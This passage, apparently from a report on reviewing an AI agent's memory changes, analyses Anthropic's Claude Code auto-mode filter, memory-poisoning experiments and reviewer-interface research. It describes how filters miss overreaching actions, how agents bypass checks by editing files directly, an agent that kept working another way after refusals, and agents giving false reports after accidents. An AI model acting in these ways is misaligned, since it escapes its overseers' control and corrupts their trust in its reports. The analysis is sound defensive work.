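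The ratings below are judgements. They assume that entries removed from review take effect, unless the agent stops proposing them or the program merges copies.

| Tactic | Volume saved | Risk of unseen misses | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct the source | High if one source dominates | Low, but useful entries may be lost | Moderate for alert counts, weak for harm |
| Retire unused checks | Moderate, about 15% at Vanderbilt | Moderate to high | Moderate for alert counts, weak for harm |
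| Merge exact duplicates | Low to moderate | Low | Weak |
| Sort by severity | None unless the lowest tier skips review | Low if people still read every tier, moderate otherwise | Moderate: Paterno and colleagues and the Dutch trial |
| Exempt trusted sources | Depends on the source | Low for the owner's own facts, high for outside material | Very weak |
| Write narrow standing rules | Low to moderate | Moderate | Weak, with one discouraging experiment on broader rules |
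| Review a random sample | Very high | High, but the sample gives an estimate | Weak as a replacement for full review |
| Grant broad permanent permissions | Very high | Very high | Good figures on use, none on harm |
| Bundle unlike items | High for prompts, none for reading | High | Indirect |

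## Giving a model the first look

A fixed rule can merge two identical proposals, but it can't determine whether "archive the packaging supplier's mail" goes further than the shop owner asked. A language model can compare each entry with her request and show her only the ones it flags. The best-documented filter of this kind checks a coding agent's commands. A few tests of filters for memory entries had less encouraging results.

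### A fast check and a slow one

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the filter that replaces most permission prompts in Claude Code. Some actions skip it. Reading and searching files change nothing, and users can review edits inside the project folder later through version control. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go through two steps:

1. A model gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action. Its instructions tell it to lean towards blocking.
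2. If the answer is to block, the model gets the same material again, with instructions to reason carefully. The second answer decides.

The slow check can remove a flag but never add one, so it can only reduce false alarms and increase misses. Anthropic measured both effects.

| | Fast check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 by its employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
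| Overreaching actions missed, out of 52 from real sessions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overreaching action goes beyond what the user authorised. For example, someone asks the agent to clean up old branches of a project and it starts deleting the shared copies. By these figures, the slow check dismissed about 95% of the false flags and 11% of the correct flags on overreaching actions. The sample had only 52 of those actions, so the true miss rate for both checks could be from about 9% to 30%. It also came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so it leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

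In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the filter had detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. A general request to tidy up a proposed change, for example, does not authorise overwriting the project's history. A memory filter could easily make the same mistake by treating the shop owner's instruction to keep the Monday routine as consent to the archive rule.

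### What the filter doesn't read

The filter gets the user's messages and the agent's actions. It does not get the agent's explanations, because an agent can argue persuasively for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user implicitly approved it earlier. It also doesn't get the files and web pages the agent has read, since these may contain instructions meant to mislead any model that reads them.

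The filter did worse on the overreaching actions when Anthropic also showed it the explanations and the outside material. When Anthropic withheld that material and the user's messages, the filter missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the filter can't tell where a detail came from. If the agent cancels a job using a job number the user never mentioned, the filter can't check whether the agent looked the number up or invented it. Anthropic accepts this limitation for commands, because sending passwords to a stranger is wrong whatever prompted it. But a memory such as "The accountant has a new email address" may be true or false, depending largely on who sent the message. A memory filter should therefore get the owner's messages and the program's record of the entry's origin, but not the agent's argument for saving it.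 To check a fact against its source, the filter must also read the source, which exposes it to any instructions hidden there.

### The same queue with measured rates

The invented company's agents propose 400 changes a day, 4 of them bad, and its reviewer has an hour to review the queue. The table applies Anthropic's rates for real traffic and overreaching actions to that queue.

| | Fast check alone | Both checks |
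|---|---|---|
| Changes sent to the reviewer each day | 37 | 5 |
| Share of those that are bad | 10% | 68% |
| Time for each | 96 seconds | 12 minutes |
| Bad changes that take effect unread, per 100 days | 26 | 68 |

These rates are for commands, not memory entries, and a memory filter could do much better or worse. But at these rates, the shorter queue leaves out some bad changes, so the reviewer has to catch a larger share of the rest. If she catches 80% of the bad changes in the longer queue, she has to catch 90% in the shorter one to stop as many. If she catches more than 89% in the longer queue, even perfect review of the shorter one can't match it.

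The company could also use the slow check to order the queue without removing anything. Each day, about 32 changes fail the fast check and then pass the slow one. Only one in 78 of them is bad, but they include about 60% of the bad changes that get past both checks. The reviewer could spend three minutes on each of the five changes that failed both checks and still have about 83 seconds for each of the 32.

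### A harder test

Miss rates depend on the work an agent does. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the same filter on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks. The user's goal was clear, but the request left open how far the agent could go or how much risk it could take. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and 81% of the dangerous ones went through (95% confidence interval 74% to 87%).

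Part of the problem was that the filter never checks file edits, which made up 36.8% of the 253 actions. When the usual clean-up command was unavailable, agents often edited the underlying files instead. Among the 160 actions it did check, the filter still missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they chose tasks that would be hard to judge.

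Some agents keep their memory in ordinary text files, so a filter that checks only the function for saving memories will miss any edits an agent makes directly to those files.

### The filter against human reviewers

In August 2026, Anthropic compared the filter with its 1,053 testers, who had refused 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. The filter blocked 89% of the same commands, and its block rate did not fall as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved, while the testers refused only 6 that it allowed.

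Those figures also suggest that having the testers check what the filter let through would have added little. The testers stopped only 6 (5%) of the 116 commands that the filter missed. If the two sets of misses had been unrelated, they would have stopped about 16, so the commands that the filter missed were probably harder for people to catch as well. The comparison covers only clearly dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the filter and the testers would each have blocked.

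Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged. A model graded how much harm each session had done and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Serious harm the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the filter. Users could choose their mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, so if the monitoring flagged trivial incidents more often in sessions with the filter, that alone would have lowered their percentage.

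Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, found weaknesses in the filter by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the filter more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Among attacks Anthropic had not seen, the revised filter caught about half of those the original had missed and missed about 2% of those the original had caught. Across all the attacks, including those Anthropic had studied, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

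Another firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack Anthropic's models with hidden instructions, and none succeeded with the filter on. This is weak evidence for the filter, because only 0.09% of such attacks succeeded against the latest models without it. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an attack that wasn't in the fixed test set later worked in most of the few runs tried.

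The evidence is fairly strong that this filter catches more of the obviously dangerous commands than people who click through prompts do. It doesn't show that the filter is better than careful review, and Anthropic acknowledges that the filter may be worse for users who examine each action.

### Screening memory entries

How many bad memory entries a model catches depends heavily on how the researchers worded them. In *MEMSAD* (2026), a small language model caught every planted entry, because the entries contained obvious commands such as an order to override safety checks. Torres and colleagues used a similar method on emails they had planted for an office assistant. The model flagged 85% of the emails that gave orders, but only 6% of those that made the same request politely or presented it as a fact.

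In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested a memory system made by his own company. The system screens every entry in four stages, the last of which uses a language model. The screening caught 83% of instructions hidden in material from tools and wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contained suspicious-looking words. Karunanidhi then added 360 plainly worded false statements, such as a claim that a user with 20 playlists had 15. The screening refused none of them. The false statements made up about 1.2% of the memory, but the share of questions the system answered correctly fell from 85% to 30%.

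Defences against hidden instructions look for text meant to direct the model. A wrong number of playlists contains no instruction, and a filter can detect the error only if it has another source for the right number. This also helps explain why retraining did so little to improve the detectors that Dash and colleagues tested.

A filter can do better if it checks an entry's source and possible effects. In the strictest version of the defence that Torres and colleagues built, a model scores each entry on seven points, including whether it could change the agent's behaviour, who supplied it and whether it contradicts other memories. A fixed formula combines the scores, and a second model looks for signs that the entry manipulated the first. With three of the four models tested, this defence let in about 15% of the planted entries, with little harm to the assistant's ordinary work. With the fourth,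 a much smaller model, it let in 77%. The attackers did not adapt to the defence, so one who did might get more entries through.

*MemPoison* (2026) compares several defences on 1,227 cases, using ten models. Without a defence, planted memories steered the agent's answer in 62.6% of cases. When a model judged entries before the agent saved them, the rate fell to 17.8%. A consistency check reduced it to 20.1%, but unevenly. Entries that were harmful by themselves succeeded in 4.8% of cases, compared with 27.8% for entries that did harm only when a particular situation arose later.

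Nobody planted the shop owner's archive rule, but it resembles those delayed entries because it fits everything the agent knows when it proposes it. A consistency check is also unreliable for legitimate updates, because any new address for the accountant, real or false, contradicts the old one.

### Honest mistakes

*ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tests a filter meant to catch honest mistakes. A model rates how well the available context supports a proposed fact, on a scale from 0 to 1. It does this five times, and the program saves the fact if the average rating is at least 0.7.

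The researchers took two collections of real conversations and made a false copy of each of 91 facts by changing one detail, such as the country someone had moved from. They stored the correct version in the agent's memory, then offered both versions to the filter, so half of the offered facts were wrong. After filtering, 34% of the saved facts were wrong in one collection and 37% in the other. The table converts these results into error rates and applies them to the company's 400 changes.

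| | Long conversations | Shorter, more focused conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong facts saved | 30% | 54% |
| Correct facts rejected | 42% | 7% |
| Changes the reviewer would get each day | 169 | 30 |

Neither result would be good enough for the company, because the first filter sends the reviewer far too much and the second lets through more than half of the bad changes. Zhang and Li found that facts scattered across a long conversation were hard to confirm, and that the model could accept plausible errors when the context didn't show whether they were true. On short, unambiguous invented texts, only 1.2% of the saved facts were wrong. Such a filter is therefore better suited to facts from a single document than to lessons drawn from weeks of conversation.

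### Errors that repeat

A model is more likely to repeat its mistakes than a tired reviewer, whose mistakes are partly random and who may catch on a second look what she missed on the first. Zhang and Li found that asking the model ten times instead of once improved accuracy by two percentage points at most, even on the invented texts. If the same model also wrote the entry, it may misread the source in the same way both times. A different model may help, but it could make similar mistakes if it was trained on similar data.

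Attackers can exploit repeatable mistakes because wording that works once will probably work again. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tested language models as filters for security alerts in a simulated company network. A model removed 90% of the false alarms it received, but also closed the alerts for 31% to 44% of the real attacks. It closed more alerts for real attacks when attackers wrote an innocent explanation into a field they controlled. Canale also trained a small model by rewarding correct verdicts, and in all six training runs it dismissed more alerts about unfamiliar kinds of attack than it had before.

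The filter became much safer when fixed rules limited what it could close. The highest-risk alerts went straight to analysts, and the model could close others only if it was at least 90% confident. With these limits, it closed none of the 25 real attacks left to it in three simulations. However, it closed four in three new simulations. The simulations assumed unusually complete records, so a real network would probably be harder.

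Other filters have done better. *CORTEX* (2025) describes systems that substantially reduced analysts' work while missing few attacks, including one that learned to close alerts by imitating analysts' past decisions. Such a filter depends on those decisions being good. If a memory filter learned from a reviewer who approves everything, it would learn to do the same.

A filter can also make the reviewer less careful. She may assume that anything it passed is safe, or start rejecting whatever it flags, since about two in three flagged changes in the short queue are bad. Zhang and Li warn that users may treat filtered memories as verified facts, even though the model has only compared them with a source that may be wrong.

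### When to rely on a filter

A model filter is worth using when a human reviewer would otherwise approve nearly everything, provided that a person still reviews entries about payments, recipients and the gate's own settings. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, describes a similar division of work among some engineers who use Claude Code. They let the filter handle routine coding but check messages to other people and changes to live systems themselves.

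The owner also needs to know the filter's miss rate on her own kinds of entry. Counting blocks won't give her this, because the count doesn't show how many blocks were right or what the filter missed. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a block, and presents this as evidence that the filter is useful, but the figure has the same limits. A proper test would include honest errors, politely worded false facts and rules that go wrong only later. With 200 bad test entries, a measured miss rate of 17% would be accurate to within about five percentage points. She needs to repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change.

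Someone should also read a sample of what the filter passes. If the company used both checks, only about one in 580 passed changes would be bad, so a random sample of 200 would usually contain none. Most of the sample should come from changes that failed the fast check but passed the slow one, where bad changes are about seven times as common. A few should come from the rest, in case both checks miss the same kind of bad change.

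Finally, a person should review uncertain entries. Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session, which stops an agent from trying endless variations. A memory gate could similarly turn to a reviewer when an agent keeps rewording a rejected entry, and show all the versions together. If the filter fails or gives no clear result, the entry should stay in quarantine until someone has read it.

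## What the reviewer sees, and when

A reviewer's chance of noticing a mistake in an entry depends partly on what the screen shows and what she was doing when the entry appeared. The evidence on both comes mostly from programming, hospitals and login security, so the advice here about memory review is inferred from those fields.

### One rule, shown two ways

Suppose the shop owner's agent finishes the Monday inbox and reports, "I've improved your routine so that supplier mail takes less of your time." She would probably approve. The sentence is true, but it doesn't mention archiving or identify the supplier, so she can't find the mistake however carefully she reads.

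A better review item for the same rule might look like this:

| Part of the item | What the shop owner sees |
|---|---|
| Change | New line in "Monday inbox": "Archive all mail from the packaging supplier" |
| What it replaces | Nothing. This supplier's mail currently stays in the inbox. |
| Source | Three messages from Monday 2 March, all receipts, and her instruction to keep the routine |
| Agent's reason | "These messages needed no action." |
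| Later effect | Runs every Monday from 9 March. In the past three months it would have archived 14 messages: 12 receipts and 2 invoices. |
| Undo | Restores the old routine and lists what the rule archived. Cannot reverse a late payment. |

The two invoices are the most useful detail. The program finds them by trying the rule on old mail without moving anything, so the owner can see what the rule would already have hidden instead of having to imagine what it might hide later. This test won't work for a new supplier with no past mail, and three months of messages might happen to contain no invoice. A fact such as the accountant's new address can't be tested this way, but the program can show its next likely use, such as the tax return due on Thursday.

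The program should fill in everything except the reason from its own records, because an agent's account is least reliable when something has gone wrong. Zhong and colleagues collected reports of accidents with coding agents. Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%. One agent reported "No problems occurred" just after erasing a file. These are accident reports, so the percentages don't apply to ordinary work.

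OpenClaw comes close to this layout when a user turns on its drafts. It shows each draft with the reason for it. A change to an existing skill appears as a comparison with the current text, and a new skill appears as its full instructions. The user can also ask the agent to go through the waiting drafts in chat and recommend which to keep. This is quicker, but the user then relies on a summary from the agent that wrote the drafts. Notices about changes already in force are even shorter. In the manual's example, the reader learns that the agent updated a skill and "tightened the rollback step", but can't judge from this whether the new step is right.

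A comparison can also mislead if it leaves something out. In its August 2026 release, OpenClaw began to label comparisons between saved versions when part of the difference was missing. An approval screen needs the same label, and it shouldn't offer an approve button for text the reviewer has had no chance to see.

More detail eventually stops helping. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 42.1% of respondents said they sometimes skim or skip an agent's displayed reasoning because they are short of time, tired or faced with too much information. When a permission request appears, 31.8% check the file it names and 25.2% concentrate on the command or title. The first two lines of a memory item should therefore contain the action, the person or file it affects, and the worst result of the trial run. The main screen can quote the relevant sentence and link to the source messages.

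Well-placed information can help reviewers without giving them anything extra to do. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* examined more than 2.5 million medical orders and found fewer orders for the wrong patient when the patient's photograph appeared at the top of the record. Patients with photographs may have differed in other ways, so the photographs may not explain the whole difference. In a memory queue, a line such as "first message ever from this address" beside the accountant's supposed new details could serve a similar purpose.

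### While the work is fresh

Programmers at Facebook fixed far more of the issues reported by Infer, a program that looks for mistakes in code without running it, when the reports arrived during code review. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano and colleagues, 2019) describes how Infer first checked the whole Android app every night. The team picked out 20 to 30 issues and assigned them to the developers who seemed best able to fix them, but the developers fixed almost none. The team then had Infer comment on each proposed change during code review, usually within 15 to 20 minutes. The share of reported issues that developers fixed rose to more than 70%, although the analysis and its rate of false alarms had stayed the same.

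The developers offered two explanations. An issue from the nightly list forced them to put aside the problem they were working on and recall another, and it might also concern code they had never touched. A comment during review doesn't force them to switch problems, and it usually concerns code they have worked on.

This was a change of practice, not a controlled experiment. During code review, Infer normally reports only the problems that a change has just introduced, so the developers also got newer warnings about their own work, and timing can't explain the whole effect. In a memory queue, however, an item shown promptly is also new and about the reviewer's own recent work. If the shop owner sees the archive rule as she finishes Monday's inbox, she still remembers that the supplier sent only receipts that day, but by Friday she may have forgotten.

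Lists can work for people whose job is to go through them. Outside code review, Facebook's security engineers search and sort alarms from another program, Zoncolan. They also get its warnings about code under review. Distefano and colleagues write that more than 80% of Zoncolan's reports led to action.

Hospital studies on interruptions are mixed. *Implementing prescriber-pharmacist collaboration to improve evidence-based medication prescribing* (Barnes, Choi and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of drug interaction alerts in which prescribers changed the prescription 18.6% of the time when the alert interrupted them and 8.4% when it didn't. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* also found that clinicians responded much more to interrupting alerts.

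*Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reports a result that seems to point the other way, but it doesn't contradict the other two because it doesn't compare pop-ups with quieter versions of the same pop-ups. In 22 studies, prescribers accepted 39% of the advice from pop-ups that interrupted them and 62% of the advice that reached them by other means. Only seven studies covered other means. In four the alert went to a pharmacist, in two it came by fax or post, and in one the prescriber started the check.

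Interrupting reviewers is a good way to get a response, but these figures don't show whether the response was right. A quarantined memory rarely needs a quick answer. The table lists suggested times to ask reviewers about different kinds of change.

| When to ask | Changes that suit it | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| At once, interrupting the user | A change that the current task needs and that affects a payment, a recipient or a permission | Encourages a quick click to get back to work |
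| At the end of the task | Rules and skills that the agent drew from the task, and corrections to them | The user may want to leave |
| In a daily batch | Minor facts from background reviews, and items for a specialist | The user has forgotten the context |

The accountant's new address would justify an interruption only if the agent were about to send something there. Otherwise it could wait until the end of the task. A daily batch works better if the program groups the entries by the task they came from, so the owner has to recall each task only once.

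Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's intermediate steps rather than leave decisions to the end, since one early error can spoil every later step. A quarantined entry can't spoil later work this way, because the agent isn't using it yet.

Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes until the user accepts them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less often. In 11 other tasks with hidden damage, the agents found and reversed it in eight, and the system held the changes for the user to judge in the remaining three. Holding changes until the end therefore needn't slow the agent down, but the user still has to notice what is wrong with the changes.

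### A block that worked too well

A designer worried about careless approval may want to make approval difficult. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a randomised trial in which a hospital system tried this. The trial targeted the combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in patients taking warfarin.

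The trial randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to two groups. In one, the software blocked any order that would combine the drugs unless the clinician phoned the pharmacy or entered that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. In the other, pharmacists continued to phone clinicians about the risk.

The block changed prescribing a great deal. Clinicians did not repeat the order within ten minutes after 57% of the 194 alerts, compared with 13.5% of the 148 orders in the comparison group that would have set off an alert. The effect was largest in the first three months and then declined steadily, though the groups still differed at the end.

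The hospital's ethics board had at first questioned whether it was right to deny the comparison group such an obviously useful alert. It then stopped the trial early because four patients in the group with the block had a treatment delayed or missed. One got the antibiotic three days late, and another, who was critically ill, did not get it as a preventive measure. The other two got warfarin one day and three days late. The alerts in this group concerned 52 patients, so about one in 13 was affected.

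The four patients' records showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. The trial also didn't establish how much bleeding the block had prevented, so it can't show whether the block did more harm than good. In HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*, Strom said that such alerts should be used "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. His example was a pregnant woman whose doctor orders isotretinoin, a drug that can cause birth defects.

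An alert that people follow can still have bad effects if its advice doesn't suit every patient. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviewed 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing. But in one, infections rose after an alert encouraged surgeons to stop preventive antibiotics sooner.

Blocking a memory usually does less harm than delaying a drug, but it can still cause problems. Suppose the accountant really has moved, the tax return is due tonight, and only a security specialist who is away until Monday can approve the new address. The gate should allow a temporary exception for cases like this. The owner could phone the accountant on the old number to confirm the move, then send this one return to the new address while the memory stays in quarantine.

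### Questions that require reading

Number matching, the login step that asks for a number shown on another screen, is a more useful kind of friction. A thief who has stolen an employee's password can otherwise send approval requests to her phone until she taps "Approve" to make them stop. With number matching, a tap isn't enough, because she must also enter a number that she can't see on the thief's screen. The thief can still call her, pretend to be from the IT department and read out the number.

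A hospital trial tested whether clinicians would place fewer orders for the wrong patient if they first had to confirm or type the patient's details. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned clinicians to three groups. One group saw the patient's name, gender and age and clicked once to confirm them. Another had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open. The third did neither. Typing the details cut wrong-patient orders by 41%, a figure that *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) cites, and the single click reduced them by less. The emergency department in the 2016 article introduced its own version of the typing step and recorded 35% fewer of these errors during an eight-week project, which is too short to show whether people eventually type the details without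 thinking.

The typing step suited the risk of mixing up patients because the clinician had to type details that distinguish one patient from another. The same step would do little for the accountant's address. If a thief supplied the address, the owner would only be copying the thief's text. She needs to compare it with something outside the message, such as what the accountant says on the phone.

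For the archive rule, the program could show the owner three old messages from the supplier, one of them an invoice, and ask which she would want archived. It would show the agent's proposal only after she answers. If she doesn't choose the invoice, the program can point out that the rule would have archived it. This order keeps her from answering by reflex and keeps the agent's suggestion from influencing her answer.

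Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this order in a 2021 experiment in which people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI system. In one version, participants made their own choice before they saw the advice. In others, they had to ask for the advice or wait for it. Taken together, these designs made people follow wrong advice less often than designs that displayed the advice with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this over-reliance most. An owner who had to answer questions about every entry would soon get annoyed, so the questions should be limited to the few entries that could do serious harm.

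Requiring a reason for an override seems to add little. Hussain and colleagues looked at several common variations on medical pop-ups, including severity levels, shortcuts for common corrections and compulsory override reasons, and none appeared to make prescribers accept more advice. Prescribers also may not follow through on the reasons they give. When they chose "will monitor", one study that Hussain and colleagues cite found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of cases. A memory gate could instead ask the owner for a fact, such as the date she phoned the accountant, which she could make up only knowingly.

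Any such step fails a simple test if someone could complete it with the entry hidden. A second "Are you sure?" box, a five-second countdown and a menu of stock reasons all fail, as does a new colour scheme, though it may slow habituation. Choosing which of three messages to archive passes because the answer depends on the entry.

### Who should decide

Changing the reviewer was the only variation that appeared to help in Hussain and colleagues' review. Prescribers accepted advice more often and more consistently when the software alerted a pharmacist who then spoke to them. This may be because the pharmacists passed on only the advice that made sense, or because people accept advice more readily from a colleague. The finding rests on four studies of particular problems, such as the choice of antibiotics, and acceptance doesn't prove that the advice was right.

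Barnes and colleagues directly tested whether it matters who reviews a notice. Their software looked for patients whose dose of a blood thinner no longer matched the official instructions, often because the patient's age, weight or kidney function had changed. It sent nearly identical notices at random to either the prescriber or a specialist pharmacist. Within seven days, someone had changed the prescription after 26% of the notices to prescribers and 21% of those to pharmacists, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The pharmacists had no authority to change prescriptions, and prescribers at this hospital may already have routinely consulted them, so the same two people could have discussed a case in either group.

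The pharmacists did seem better than prescribers at telling cases apart. They secured a change in 28% of cases well outside the dosing limits and 17% of those close to a limit, where the patient's weight might soon drift back across it. Prescribers changed about the same share of both. The researchers made this comparison only after the trial, so it needs confirmation. Each notice took a pharmacist 7.9 minutes on average, and a memory specialist might need as long to trace a suspicious entry.

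The best reviewer of a memory is usually whoever knows the fact. A security specialist would have to ask the shop owner whether she wants her supplier's receipts archived. But the owner may be unable to tell whether an email is forged or what a script inside a skill does. When an entry raises both kinds of question, each person should get the one they can answer. For example, the owner decides whether the agent should book couriers automatically, and the specialist checks whether the script does only that. Facebook similarly sends security warnings to the security engineer on duty, who can comment on a colleague's code before it is merged.

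Two people can also check the same entry. If each independently misses 20% of bad entries, both will miss only 4%. In practice, they will often miss the same ones, because they see the same incomplete screen or because the second trusts the first. The second reviewer should therefore decide before seeing the first one's answer. *Barriers and Facilitators for Medication Safety in Emergency Care* interviewed 26 people about independent double checks of high-risk drugs and found that a distraction-free zone would make the checks easier. Double checks take at least twice as much reviewer time, so a company should reserve them for changes such as new bank details.

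### Approve, edit, reject or defer

An approval should cover only the exact text on the screen. In OpenClaw's August release, a proposal that changed after review went back for another review. The same should apply when the reviewer asks the agent for an edit. If the owner asks it to change the rule to archive only the supplier's receipts, then before the change takes effect she should see the new wording and the result of running it on the same 14 old messages. If she types the new wording herself, the program can save it as written, but the trial run is still worth showing because her own rule may also catch messages she didn't expect.

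Reviewers need to be able to specify how much a rejection rules out. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had refused several of an agent's requests. The agent stopped asking and went on working by some other means, and the developer couldn't tell whether it was still within the limits he had set. The researchers recommend separate ways to refuse a single action and to rule out a whole approach. The shop owner might likewise choose between "not this wording" and "never hide mail from suppliers". The agent could still propose a rule for receipts after the first choice, but after the second it should not propose any rule that hides supplier mail.

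Deferring is reasonable when the owner needs to check something, but a "later" button can become another way to dismiss the item. In the study of tobacco alerts, clinicians who postponed an alert saved no time compared with those who dealt with it, partly because the alert kept coming back. The researchers suggest a longer gap before it returns, or a limit of two or three appearances per visit. When the owner defers an entry, a memory gate could prompt her for a date or an event to defer it to, such as "when the accountant rings back", and reject the entry as expired if she defers it a third time. A deferred entry should stay in quarantine.

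The program should not count the owner's silence as approval. OpenClaw follows this rule for its drafts, which never load while they wait for a decision. The exception is an entry on the delay route. Its notice should give the date the entry will take effect, and the system should record that nobody made a decision.

A review queue can also be empty because the gate has broken. During the trial of notices about blood thinners, a software upgrade introduced an error that blocked many of the notices, and the median number fell from 28 a month to 9. The error lasted about seven months, partly because the numbers had always varied from month to month. An owner who sees an empty queue could easily conclude that her agent has learned nothing new. A weekly message with the number of changes the agent proposed, and the number that took effect without review, would help her tell a quiet week from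 a broken gate.

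## Testing whether reviewers still catch bad changes

A weekly count of proposals shows an owner that her approval gate is running, but not whether reviewers are catching bad changes. The other figures she is likely to have don't show this either. A high approval rate could come from a perfect reviewer of mostly safe changes, or from reviewers like most of Anthropic's testers, who approved a clearly dangerous command. An empty queue is just as ambiguous, because the fastest way to empty it is to approve everything.

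Satisfaction is no better a guide to whether reviewers catch bad changes. Yan's participants felt firmly in control even in the group with standing rules, which blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions. That group's ratings of effort, uncertainty, understanding and willingness to use the system also didn't reliably differ from those of the other groups.

Measuring a catch rate requires knowing which items were bad. The owner can plant bad items or have a second person reread real decisions. She can also check the log for signs of careless review, which takes less work but gives much weaker evidence.

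### Why a quiz would flatter the reviewer

The simplest test would be a quiz with 40 changes, 20 of them bad. The reviewer would probably catch a larger share of the bad changes in the quiz than in her real queue, because people miss targets more often when they are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner showed this in 2005 with volunteers searching images for a target, and psychologists call it the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that in later experiments, rarity alone raised the miss rate from about 10% to 30% or 40%.

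Caruso and colleagues pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications to find out what rarity changes. They separated a searcher's ability to tell targets from other items, called sensitivity (*d*′), from the amount of evidence she wants before she reports a target, called her criterion (*c*). If *H* is the share of targets she reports and *F* is the share of harmless items she wrongly reports, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½ (*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)),

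where *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Rarity made people much more reluctant to report a target, by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). It had no reliable effect on sensitivity. The shift may be smaller than this, because small studies reported the largest effects, a common sign that weaker results went unpublished.

A reviewer can miss many more bad changes just because she has become reluctant to reject. Suppose she rejects 80% of bad changes and 10% of harmless ones, which gives a *d*′ of about 2.1. If months of harmless changes make her so reluctant that she rejects only 1% of harmless ones, then at the same *d*′ she rejects only 42% of bad ones. She can still tell the two apart as well as before, so more training in recognizing bad changes might not help her much.

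The rarity of each kind of target seems to matter too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-search game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the 30 items that each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, a memory reviewer who regularly catches outdated prices could miss a forged bank account that appears only once a year.

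Professionals are also susceptible, and Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between them and novices. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers.

These experiments all used images, so the size of the effect in a queue of written entries is unknown. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people and attributed most of the misses to drifting attention. That explanation would apply just as well to text.

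### Planting known mistakes

A better test adds test items, called seeds, to the queue that the reviewer already works through. Airports do this with X-ray images. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that inserts a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass an image test before returning to work. Screeners at the European airport in this study caught 88% of the artificial threats.

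That score may overstate how well screeners would find a real weapon, because they can learn to spot the editing instead. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged about a third to contain an editing fault or an unlikely scene, such as a gun in plain view on top of a small purse. They said this of 65% of the images with threats added to loose items in a tray and 8% of those with threats added to bags.

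For a memory queue, the airport experience and the laboratory work suggest these rules:

- A seed must never take effect. The program keeps the list of seeds where neither the reviewer nor the agent can see it, refuses to activate anything on the list, and deletes each seed after the decision. If the reviewer defers a seed so that she can phone the accountant, the program should count that as a catch and tell her before she calls.
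- Seeds should look like the rest of the queue, with a source, a comparison with the current text and a trial run. Real past mistakes make good models. If a colleague can pick the seeds out of a mixed batch by their formatting or dates, they need rewriting.
- They should cover every kind of mistake that worries the owner, such as a forged address, a rule that is too broad, an outdated fact, and a change that removes a check.
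- Reviewers should know that the queue contains seeds, though not which items they are. Someone who discovers a secret test may reasonably feel tricked, and may then treat every odd entry as another one.

The owner should also plant some harmless changes that look odd, as the mammography researchers planted healthy cases. Otherwise, a reviewer could get a perfect score by rejecting everything. A reviewer whose job depends on the score has a strong motive to do that, so it is better to use the results to improve the queue and the screen than to rank people.

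### Whether the test changes the reviewer

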